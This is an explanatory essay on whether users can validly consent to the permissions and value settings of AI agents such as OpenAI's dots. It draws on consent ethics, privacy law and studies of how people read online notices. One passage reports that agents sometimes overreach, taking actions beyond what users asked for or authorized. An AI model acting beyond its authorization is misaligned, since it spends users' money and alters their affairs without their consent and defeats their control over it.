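# Can users meaningfully consent to the values and permissions of AI agents that act for them?

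## What users are asked to agree to when an AI agent acts for them

An AI agent is an AI system that, besides answering questions, takes actions for a user, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment card. Before an agent can do much, its user has to decide what it may access or change and, in part, what it should prioritize. The user makes each decision with a click, a typed sentence or a fingerprint, which the agent's maker treats as agreement. In ethics and law, agreement counts as consent only under certain conditions, including that the person understands the matter and is free to refuse. Applying those conditions requires first knowing what the user agreed to.

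Agents became able to act for ordinary people in late 2025, according to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. Before then, they write, agents could search the web and help with messages, but could do so little of what users might want that nobody needed to ask whether they should do more. A capable agent could now compare prices, negotiate terms, manage subscriptions and challenge unfair charges.

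OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells a version of these agents called "dots". When dots launched on September 29, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several of them. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), a dot is always on, has its own computer and works across whichever apps the user connects. The user gives it goals and defines what it can do on its own.

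### The choices, one at a time

Users are first asked to give the agent access to their accounts, and this access is broader than it looks. Pattison and colleagues describe how some agents work through a browser where the user is already logged in, or use the cookies that keep the user logged in. Unless its access is restricted, such an agent can reach everything the login opens, including the order history and saved cards, even if the errand needs only one page. The user's permission may also not be enough. Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard forming in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs authorization from the platform as well as from the user.

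Permissions narrow that access. A permission is a setting that fixes which data an agent may use and which actions it may take. For example, an agent may be allowed to read the calendar but not the mailbox, or to draft messages but not send them. Many permissions are standing rules, which the user sets in advance for a whole class of actions, usually to "allow", "ask" or "never". OpenAI gives dots a feature for this called Custom Rules. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (2026), Amanda Caswell is glad to have an assistant that acts without waiting for a request, but sees a big difference between an AI that finds a better deal on the internet bill and one that signs its user up with the new provider. Standing rules can allow the search but require the agent to ask before it agrees to the contract.

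When an agent has to ask before acting, the user sees an approval prompt. The most formal prompts are for payments. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with a token that stands in for the user's card number. So far it is available only to US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan. For each purchase, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items, learns the total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check on every purchase as a selling point. But Steele reports that the company's goal is for users to delegate more over time and for agents to eventually have more control.

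In the last group of choices, which looks the most harmless, users tell an agent what sort of character to have ("be blunt", "be warm") and what to prioritize ("my time matters more than my money", "buy from small shops when you can"). They may type this into custom instructions or mention it in passing in a conversation that the system stores in memory. A chatbot told to "be blunt" is blunt with the user who asked for it, but an agent given the same instruction may also be blunt when it writes to the user's landlord.

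### Permissions and value settings

An instruction such as "my time matters more than my money" is a value setting, meaning a setting or instruction that determines how an agent weighs goals against each other when it chooses among permitted actions. Permissions and value settings often appear on the same screen, but they have different effects. In a simple model, permissions determine the set of actions open to the agent, *A*, and value settings determine the weights, *w*, by which it ranks those actions. The agent then takes the action in *A* that ranks highest under *w*.

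Suppose a user wants to fly to a wedding, and the agent finds two flights. Flight X costs $180 and takes 9 hours. Flight Y costs $300 and takes 4. Only price and time matter, so a single weight will do: let *w* be the dollar value of an hour of the user's time. The agent picks the flight with the lower full cost, where

full cost = price + *w* × hours.

That is 180 + 9*w* for X and 300 + 4*w* for Y. Y costs $120 more and saves five hours, so the two are equal when *w* is $24 an hour. Below $24 the agent books X, and above it the agent books Y.

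After a minute's thought, a user can probably say whether their figure is above or below $24. If this user chooses $30, gets flight Y, and is pleased, the setting stays at $30.

Two months later, the same user asks the agent to arrange a birthday present for their mother for up to $120. The agent finds a $35 photo book, which the user would spend about three hours putting together from their own pictures, and a $110 gift hamper, which takes none of the user's time. Under the same formula, the photo book costs 35 + 3*w* and the hamper costs 110, so the hamper is cheaper when *w* is above $25 an hour. At $30 an hour, the agent buys the hamper.

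| Value of an hour | Flight X | Flight Y | Photo book | Hamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $360 | $380 | $95 | $110 |
| $24 | $396 | $396 | $107 | $110 |
| $30 | $450 | $420 | $125 | $110 |

The arithmetic is right both times, but the second answer may still be badly wrong. Nine hours of travel are simply time lost, while three hours spent choosing pictures for one's mother are arguably most of the present. The user was thinking about airports when they typed in $30. The agent still acted within its permissions, since it was allowed to buy a gift and stayed within the budget.

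The two kinds of setting therefore require different kinds of understanding. To understand a permission, a user has to picture a class of actions, such as those involving certain messages or a particular folder, or purchases up to $120. This class may be large, but its limits are fixed. To understand a value setting, the user would have to picture the choices in which the weight will change the outcome, and those depend on options that nobody has seen yet. The settings also interact. With a spending cap of $250, flight Y is excluded from *A*, and no value of *w* can bring it back. If *A* is widened, more depends on the weights. A user who grants an agent one more permission has in effect also extended the reach of every value setting already in place, though the permission screen is unlikely to include this information.

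Approval prompts do not close this gap. The steps that Steele lists for ChatGPT Wallet show the user the item and the total, but not the options that the agent ranked lower or the reason it did so. Our gift buyer would see a hamper, a price and a request for a fingerprint. The prompt would not show the photo book, which the agent ranked lower because of a $15 difference.

The formal model simplifies the systems it describes in two ways that matter. First, a language model does not ordinarily store an explicit number like *w*. It processes "don't waste my time" and makes a choice, from which an observer can infer a value. An agent that books Y, for example, has acted as if an hour were worth at least $24. Two language models, or the same one on two days, might interpret the same sentence as $15 or as $60. Second, the distinction between the kinds of setting blurs at the extreme. "Never book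 a flight with a layover" removes actions from *A*, while "I really hate layovers" adds a penalty, but a penalty of $10,000 would work like a ban in nearly every case.

Legal and philosophical thinking about delegation fits permissions better than it fits weights. Pattison and colleagues argue that users who have a right to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent is only exercising a right the user already holds. This explains well enough how an action gets into *A*. But they also say that agents, unlike older bots, exercise judgment by choosing among options and weighing tradeoffs. A user can give an agent the full right to buy a present, but only part of the judgment needed to choose one, so the rest has to come from elsewhere.

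### Who sets what

The rest comes from the provider, which is the company that trains the model, and from any business that builds a product on that model, which OpenAI calls a "developer". Providers have begun to publish documents on how they intend their models to behave, usually called model specifications. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with the constitution that its rival Anthropic has for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. OpenAI also ranks its rules, so a reader can look up who may change each one.

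The current Spec dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care in its work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

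The ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, predates the rewrite, and Mowshowitz judges that the rewrite left it fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The highest level consists of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. Most of these are prohibitions on helping with catastrophic or violent harm (such as a request for help with a bomb), breaking the law, or undermining the chain of command. Nearly everything else is a default, a best guess at what people want when they have not said. Some defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, change only on an explicit instruction. Others, such as tone, can change implicitly as a conversation develops. OpenAI treats truthfulness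 more strictly because such things should not "quietly drift based on vibes". This is close to an argument about consent, that the model should take a different stance only if the user has asked for it.

A business that deploys the model can give it instructions that take precedence over the user's. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version from 2024, has an example that still shows this order. A developer tells the model to act as a math tutor for a ninth-grader and to give hints, never the full solution. If the student then demands the solution, the model should follow the developer's instruction. The same could happen with the wedding trip. A travel company might build a booking agent and confine it to partner airlines. If flight Y belongs to another airline, it never enters *A*, and the user who set $30 an hour gets a slower flight with no sign that the setting had no effect.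 OpenAI commits never to use system messages (standing instructions that the user does not normally see) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that most rules in the new Spec are defaults that users and developers can change. One recent change directly affects agents. It concerns the principle on side effects, meaning whatever else an agent alters on the way to its goal. The March explanation says the model should balance avoiding irreversible steps, keeping actions in proportion to the task, and sparing people bad surprises against getting the job done quickly. These are weights in the sense used above. Until October, users could not override this principle. It is now a user-level principle, so an explicit instruction can set it aside.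 Mowshowitz regrets the move but passes on the opinion of an AI model, Claude Opus, that little changes in practice given what users could already do. Even so, a user in a hurry who types "just get it done, I don't care what else changes" is now adjusting a default that the provider used to hold fixed, though the user may think of it as a figure of speech.

The agent infers other weights that the user never set. A new subsection of the Spec describes how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer. This spares users from questions such as what an hour of their time is worth, but it also means that part of *w* is a guess about the user that the user has never seen. OpenAI recognizes this danger in principle. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes considers someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the sender might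 regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. This rule is easy to follow for one email, but harder for an agent that constantly acts on such predictions, as when it ranks forty hotels by a remembered liking for quiet streets.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and agents sometimes overreach by taking actions beyond what the user asked for or authorized. More than three parties can also be involved. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. They note that a single agent may combine a base model, plugins, a store of memories about the user and sub-agents, with different people behind each. They say a person can oversee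 such a system effectively only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A user looking at a payment prompt plainly has the power and the authority, but may not have enough knowledge, because the events that mattered may have happened several steps earlier, in a search or subtask the user never saw.

### Three designs for asking

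Online services have long relied on notice and consent, the practice of publishing terms and treating a click or continued use as agreement. Designers have proposed several fixes, and three of them appear in AI agents.

With layered consent, users first see a short summary or a preset and can then open the fuller detail. This helps because complete terms are too long for most people to read, and a summary alone leaves out what some people need. An agent might offer "cautious", "balanced" and "independent" modes, each with a link to the list of permissions it grants.

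Just-in-time consent is a request for approval at the moment an action is about to happen. It lets a person judge a particular purchase, such as a $110 hamper, instead of agreeing to "purchases" in general during setup. ChatGPT Wallet uses this kind of consent. Just-in-time requests also interrupt the user. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* records that companies and researchers at a workshop the organization held with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab counted "permission fatigue" among the hard problems, along with the need for simple ways to change and revoke permissions.

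In delegated consent, another person, organization or program gives or withholds approval on the user's behalf. It is meant for cases where an agent proposes more actions than the user has time to judge, or actions the user lacks the expertise to judge. The delegate can be a parent, an employer's IT department or software. In automated review, for example, a model checks each proposed action and lets it run, blocks it or passes it to the user. OpenAI's listed safeguards for dots include a separate check before they act.

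All three were developed for permissions or something similar, and each works less well for value settings, for a different reason. A summary can state a weight in a line ("values your time highly") without giving the user any idea that it could lead to the hamper. A prompt has to be tied to a particular event, but a weight affects every choice the agent makes. A delegate who approves purchases for someone else has to decide what that person's time is worth, and may well put it above $25 when the person would put it below, or the reverse.

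## What makes consent valid: arguments from ethics and law

A design that leaves users unsure what a value setting will do fails to secure their consent only if consent requires them to know. Ethicists have argued about that requirement mostly in medicine, where consent separates surgery from assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as one person's agreement to another's act, under a particular description of that act. Valid consent releases the other person from a duty, such as the duty not to touch someone's body or open their mail.

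The standard account of valid consent owes much to *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, which treats consent as a person's autonomous authorization of an act. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) gives the usual five conditions, taken from Beauchamp's later work. The person asking must disclose the relevant information, and the person answering must understand it, be capable of deciding, decide voluntarily, and actually give consent. Faden and Beauchamp themselves emphasize understanding rather than disclosure. A heart surgeon who needs a heart operation, for example, may already know everything a colleague could disclose.

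Most adults who set up an agent are capable of deciding, and tapping a button can count as authorization. Consent is less clearly voluntary if an employer requires the agent, or if the only alternative to accepting the provider's terms is to go without. But most of the problems are with disclosure and understanding.

European privacy law sets similar conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (quoted in Elvy, *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, 2024). People must express consent by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so failing to object does not count. According to Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), a company also needs separate consent for each type of processing.

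The requirement that consent be "specific" has no direct counterpart in the medical list, and it is the hardest of the four to apply to an agent. "Read my calendar to find a free afternoon" is specific, but people want something closer to "Use whatever you need to plan my trip," which is not. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) raises the same difficulty about data that people give to generative AI, arguing that consent can hardly be specific when the possible uses are almost unlimited, or informed when developers cannot always explain what their models produce. Agent settings are easier in one respect, because a user can change a setting later, whereas a person's voice is hard to remove from a model trained on it. The GDPR also covers only the processing of personal data, so it applies when an agent reads a mailbox but does not settle whether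 the user agreed to a gift hamper.

From conditions like these, a sceptic can build a short argument:

1. Valid consent requires a person to understand what matters in the choice.
2. Users do not understand what agent settings will do.
3. No practicable design would give them that understanding.

So users do not validly consent to agent settings, and better design will not change this. The first conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, and the second also needs premise 3. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and experiments with notices, presets and approval prompts bear on both. Premise 1 is a claim about what consent is, so it has to be tested by argument.

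The view that valid consent requires comprehension has good support. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires that research subjects have enough knowledge and comprehension to make an "enlightened decision". Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that American law should put less emphasis on technical disclosure and make physicians responsible for ensuring that patients comprehend the risks, benefits and alternatives.

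Suppose an agent offers several value presets, and a user taps "time saver" without opening the description, which gives the value of an hour of the user's time as $30. The agent later buys the user's mother the hamper instead of the photo book. If "what matters" includes consequences like this one, premise 1 implies that the user's consent was not valid.

### How much a person has to understand

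In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich argue that people giving consent need to understand much less than they need to be told. They imagine a trial of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B, tells the volunteer about both, and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it, and otherwise says the same. The volunteer agrees in both cases.

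The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet the consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, so the volunteer's understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich attribute it to the researcher, who controlled the volunteer's decision in the second case by withholding a risk. On their account, disclosure exists to prevent this kind of control. A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it.

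Consent requires much less understanding. People must understand that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act they are consenting to. They don't have to understand the act's risks or purpose. For example, someone can consent to lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

Context determines much of what people agree to. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a small sample, and the nurse could not justify taking two pints by saying the patient consented. Dougherty gives an example closer to telling an AI agent to "just sort it out". Taylor asks to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron says yes. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly complain, because Cameron did not have a punch in mind when agreeing.

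The user who tapped "time saver" met this standard fairly well. They knew that they were choosing a setting, how to choose a different one, and roughly what the agent would do with it. Their consent would still be invalid if the company had acted like the second researcher, for example by leaving out of the description that its tests showed the preset often replacing homemade presents with bought ones. The hamper may also fall outside what the user agreed to, like the second pint. That depends on whether people who pick "time saver" take it to cover presents as well as flights, which a company could find out by asking them.

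Millum and Bromwich think that enrolling someone in research can be wrong even if he understands enough to give valid consent. They describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial in which surgeons will implant a device in his brain. Billy's consent may be valid, but they agree that it would be wrong to enroll him, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows with the stakes. They apply the same idea to an expert panel that had agreed on what donors to a biobank, a store of tissue samples for research, must understand. When the panel's members learned that many willing donors did not understand all of it, a good number were reluctant to turn those donors away. Millum and Bromwich suggest that this may have been because so little was at risk.

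Dougherty objects with a case in which nobody withholds information. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free the refugee safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, so the medic uses gestures, which convey only "I could move you", and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

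The refugee understands the act, and the medic has disclosed everything that gestures allow. Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up still cannot justify moving the refugee, who knows nothing about the paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to do what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious. Millum and Bromwich could reply that the consent is valid and that the duty of care determines what the medic should do, as it does in Billy's case. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the refugee's valid consent has no bearing on the decision. Dougherty's explanation that the refugee did not know enough to consent is more natural.

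Dougherty still requires people to know only the major risks and benefits and that other options exist, not details such as the exact nature of minor side effects. A disappointing present is not a major risk, so the user's consent to "time saver" is still good enough, at least while the agent only books flights and buys gifts. If the user later lets the agent manage their insurance, the weight the preset gives to saving time could lead the agent to accept a poor settlement because contesting the claim would take twenty hours. The user's consent to the preset would then no longer be good enough, even though the preset had not changed.

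### Consent as protection against deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts premise 1 for a different reason. She thinks nobody could satisfy a demanding version of it. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she points out that people consent to an act under a description, and that their consent does not carry over to the act's consequences, even likely ones. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would imply has not consented to receiving the bad news. Longer explanations do not solve this, because people have limited time and attention and, in O'Neill's view, often get too much information already.

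O'Neill (2003) argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that consent can assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. For that purpose, people should be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent. Manson and O'Neill (2007) add in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

If O'Neill is right, it hardly matters that our user skipped the description, provided that the label was honest, the detail was available, and the user could switch back. This makes valid consent easier to get, but the consent also justifies less, because it does not carry over to consequences. A user who chose "time saver" has not thereby chosen the hamper, so the company cannot answer a complaint about the hamper by saying that the user agreed to it.

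To give valid consent, people must be able to tell whether someone is deceiving them. *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes O'Neill's requirement that patients have easy access to further layers of information, and argues that patients of alternative medicine cannot use such access to detect a falsehood. People check a claim against their other beliefs about the world, and the claims of alternative medicine do not fit with those beliefs. Users of an agent have a related problem. If they suspect that "time saver" favors shops that pay the company, they could read every layer of the description and still not find out, because they would need to see the options that the agent ranked lower.

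A more serious objection concerns cases without deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a doctor who gives an excellent explanation, one that has worked with similar patients, and then notices that this patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. Most people would say the doctor should at least try again. But nobody has deceived or coerced the patient, so the doctor would have no reason to try again if consent only guarded against deception and coercion. An agent company is often in the doctor's position, because it can see what users do next. If it noticed that many people who picked "time saver" were sending back the presents, it ought to explain the preset again, even though it had deceived no one.

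O'Neill's defenders can argue that this duty has another source, such as a general duty of care. That may well be right for doctors, who have such a duty anyway. It is less clear that software companies have one. If they don't, then either understanding matters to consent for its own sake, or the companies are free to leave the confusion uncorrected.

*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual appeals to autonomy but not her alternative. It traces informed consent to respect for persons and a liberal commitment to letting people make certain kinds of decisions for themselves. Choosing a present for one's mother is presumably that kind of decision, and deciding whether to read about a preset is perhaps another.

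### Choosing not to know

Some people deliberately skip explanations. Manson's *Why do patients want information if not to take part* cites evidence that many patients would be happy to leave decisions to their clinicians. It also cites Schneider's complaint that current procedures amount to "mandatory autonomy". Similarly, someone who uses an AI agent to save time has an obvious reason not to spend that time studying its settings.

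Dougherty argues that ignorance of a fact does not necessarily invalidate a person's consent if the party asking for consent properly disclosed the fact and the person chose not to learn it. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste and put up a sign that says "Warning" and then lists the dangers. A pedestrian who reads only the first word and takes the shortcut anyway cannot blame the officials for not telling them the rest. Dougherty says the same of people who tick a box without reading the terms, as long as the terms are of reasonable length.

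Dougherty argues that a novice diver can accept the dangers of pressure without knowing that pressure increases with depth, because the diver can still know that there are dangers, how likely they are and how bad they could be. This answers the objection that people cannot accept a risk they have never heard of, but it also limits what they can waive. People can decline to hear the details of a risk, but they still need to know that it exists, roughly how large it is and that there are other options.

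Our user does not meet this standard. Unlike the pedestrian, who saw the word "Warning", the user saw a friendly label and had no reason to suspect that the description contained anything important, so they missed the information rather than waived it. A line on the button such as "affects everything the agent buys for you" would have come closer to a warning.

It would be harder to tell the user how large the effect might be, but permissions help. A user who cannot foresee what a weight will do can still know that the agent may spend at most $120 on the present, and can decide that they do not want to know more. If the agent could spend any sum and sign any contract, the user would have no such limit to rely on. Even the $120 limit restricts only how much money the user could lose, not how disappointed the mother could be.

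Premise 1 survives these objections, but in a much weaker form. People who consent must know what kind of act they are permitting, that its main risks exist and roughly how large they are, and that they have other options. They may decline further information. Showing that users cannot predict what their agents will buy is therefore no longer enough, and the sceptic must show that users lack even this minimum knowledge and that no feasible design could provide it.

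### Doubtful consent as a weak licence

Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks it is a mistake to treat consent as either valid or invalid, as the arguments so far have done. American privacy law mostly infers consent from a posted notice and a failure to opt out, while the GDPR asks people to opt in. Solove argues that both approaches produce fictional consent, and that the European one may be worse in one respect, because when people click "accept" to get rid of a cookie banner, the company has documented express consent, which may embolden it to do more with the data. But if the law abolished consent, the government would have to decide how everyone may use their own data, including people who would gladly trade it for a discount.

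Solove's solution is to recognize "murky consent", which lies between consent and its absence and gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The licence comes with four duties:

- to obtain consent appropriately, with stricter methods for greater risks and no trickery;
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations;
- to put people's interests ahead of the company's own (a duty of loyalty);
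- not to expose people or society to unreasonable risk.

A company that breaches a duty can lose its licence. Solove deliberately leaves companies uncertain because he wants them to be nervous about relying on consent of this quality.

Solove limits the proposal to privacy, but one of the examples would also apply to an agent's settings. An American law used to require separate consent each time a company disclosed which video a customer had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single consent to cover two years of viewing. A customer who gives blanket consent may not remember the films they would rather keep private, though they might think twice if asked about a particular one. Accepting a value preset is also blanket consent, and it covers choices that have not come up yet.

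For the user who tapped "time saver", Solove's approach focuses on how the company behaved rather than what the user knew. The tap would be enough for the agent to start work. But if the preset favored shops that paid the company, the company would violate its duty of loyalty, however it had described the preset. And if people who pick such a preset would not expect it to apply to presents, the company could not rely on the tap as consent to the hamper. The duty of loyalty is less helpful when the company has nothing to gain. A loyal company would still have to make the judgment the setting was supposed to express, which is whether the hamper or the photo book was better for this user.

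Elvy, who teaches law at the University of California, Davis, agrees that privacy consent is in bad shape but disputes that low risks justify weak methods of obtaining it. It is unclear where low risk ends, and Elvy argues that a company that uses consent to justify its actions should have obtained it meaningfully, whatever the risk. Solove does not expect contract law to help, but Elvy thinks some judges have already found a workable test there. In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), a federal court in New York asked four questions to decide whether a website's customers had agreed to its terms: whether the customer knew that clicking would bind them to more than a purchase, whether the terms were easy to find, whether the page's design obscured the terms' importance, and whether the company drew attention to terms that would change a reasonable customer's understanding of their rights.

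Elvy would ask similar questions about privacy policies. A court that uses this approach can find that a customer agreed to some terms but not others. Elvy also cites *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), in which a court refused to presume that people who click a box have notice of text that they would have to scroll or follow a link to see. That reasoning would weaken a company's claim that users agreed to an explanation of "time saver" that is one tap away. Under Elvy's test, the user has probably agreed to faster flights but not to a rule about presents, because the label suggests only the first.

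The test defines what a user has agreed to more exactly than Solove's duties do, and it gives companies a reason to put surprising terms where people will see them. But it relies on notice, and a company can give notice only of effects it foresees. Solove's duties can also protect users from effects the company doesn't foresee, and Elvy also supports the duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk. The two proposals can therefore work together. The company could rely on the tap when it books flights, would have to ask again before applying the preset to gifts, and could never use it to favor shops that pay for better treatment.

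## Experiments on whether people read online terms and notices

Displaying a surprising term prominently helps only if people look at it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested whether they do by inviting 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. The sign-up page let students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. All of them then had to go through the terms of service, which take an average adult about 16 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds there, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. According to the researchers, 98% missed these clauses.

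Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, who are more likely than younger people to say that they read privacy policies. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery, and 83.4% accepted. Half of the participants spent less than 32 seconds on the 4,741-word text. Reading all of it in 32 seconds would mean reading about 9,000 words a minute, while the normal speed is 175 to 300.

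The reading times are more reliable than the counts of missed clauses. In the second study, participants described any concerns they had, and the researchers counted how many mentioned the kidney clause. Four did, but others may have seen it and taken it for a joke. The participants also believed they were helping to evaluate a site before its launch, and knew they could delete the account afterwards. With so little to lose, they may have read less than they would in real life.

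In another part of the survey, participants reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. But among those who opened NameDrop's policy, the median time was 24 seconds, so observing people's behavior is safer than relying on their own accounts.

### Real shoppers, and what reading would cost

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied whether shoppers read software licenses, using records of the pages that 48,154 monthly visitors opened on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler also used browsing records and found that making a license more prominent does little to get more people to read it. The few who did read were just as likely to buy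 when the license was one-sided as when it was not.

Reading everything would take an absurd amount of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how much for an average American in 2008. They took the median length of the policies on 75 popular websites, a typical reading speed, and an estimate of how many different sites a person visits in a year:

2,514 words ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy

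10 minutes × 1,462 sites ≈ 244 hours per year

Reading the policies would take each person 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor estimated the cost of that time by valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage ($35.86) and an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage ($4.48). Each person would read 467 policies a year at work, at a cost of $2,791, and 995 at home, at a cost of $743, for a total of $3,534. For 221 million Americans online, that comes to $781 billion a year, when all online advertising in the country was worth about $21 billion.

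The number of sites is the weakest figure, because McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts and had to guess how many sites people return to. But even the low end of their range, 181 to 304 hours, is more than four working weeks. They also value an hour at work at eight times an hour at home, which is a reason to doubt that a user has a single value of time that an agent could apply everywhere.

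### Experiments with cookie banners

Cookies are small files that let a website or its advertisers recognize a returning browser. Many sites show a banner asking permission to use them. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website to see how the answers changed.

The notice's position strongly affected whether visitors responded. About 37% responded to a box in the bottom left corner, but only 3% to a bar across the top. Whether the notice mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made a small difference, and a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference. Ticking the boxes in advance had the largest effect. About 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when every box was already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. The site showed the versions in rotation,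 so the groups presumably had similar preferences, and neither result can be taken as a measure of what visitors wanted.

Sites can also hide the option to refuse. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 12.6% of the sites they checked showed the "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the same page. Refusal has since become more widely available. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that visitors from the EU can opt out of 94.9% of the banners on EU sites, though not necessarily with one click.

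In the most realistic experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed the researchers' own cookie banners on the sites they visited. The extension passed participants' choices on to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. During ordinary browsing, when the banner was neutral, they accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them 14% of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. The table shows how other designs changed these figures, in percentage points.

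| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden behind "Settings" | +5 | −9 | +2 |
| "Accept" hidden behind "Settings" | −43 | +9 | +30 |
| "Accept" placed first | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| "Accept" placed first, other buttons gray | +3 | −2 | −2 |

The color and order of the buttons barely matter here, but requiring an extra click to refuse stops about two thirds of refusals. Most acceptances also stop when accepting takes the extra click. Many people evidently have a preference but won't click a second time to express it.

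Of those who accepted, 38.6% said they did so because they trusted the website, 21.9% because it was easier, and 17.6% because they wanted the site to work well. Among those who refused, the most commonly mentioned reason was distrust of the site. A later version of the paper, Lin (2026), adds surveys of a second American sample and a European one. Both samples' attitudes were consistent with those of the original participants.

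Other recent figures depend on who is counted. Commanders Act's *How to improve your consent rate*, a 2026 guide for website owners, gives acceptance rates of 69% on computers and 76% on phones, counting only visitors who respond to the banner. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a survey in which 39% of consumers said they accept only necessary cookies. In the American experiment, only about 17% of answers to the neutral banner were refusals or partial acceptances. The samples differ, but the claims people made about Facebook's policy are reason to treat what they say about their own behavior with some suspicion.

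### Three reasons for an uninformed yes

People may agree without reading because reading takes too much time or effort, because they have no real alternative, or because the company designed the page to make them agree. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

If the problem is the time and effort that notices take, shorter notices could help, and so could a single decision that covers many sites. Farronato and colleagues timed their neutral banner at 7.34 seconds per site, which comes to about $4 a week for someone who visits 53 sites and whose time is worth $36 an hour. They estimate that one choice for the whole browser would leave people $3.70 a week better off than the best site-by-site banner, and 62.4% of their participants preferred it.

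When a service has no alternative, carefully reading its notice leaves people better informed but gives them no more choice, and shortening the notice doesn't change that. McDonald and Cranor point out that a shopper can compare three bookshops' privacy policies, but that Wikipedia has no direct substitute. A competitor would help, as would a rule that people can refuse the terms and still use the service.

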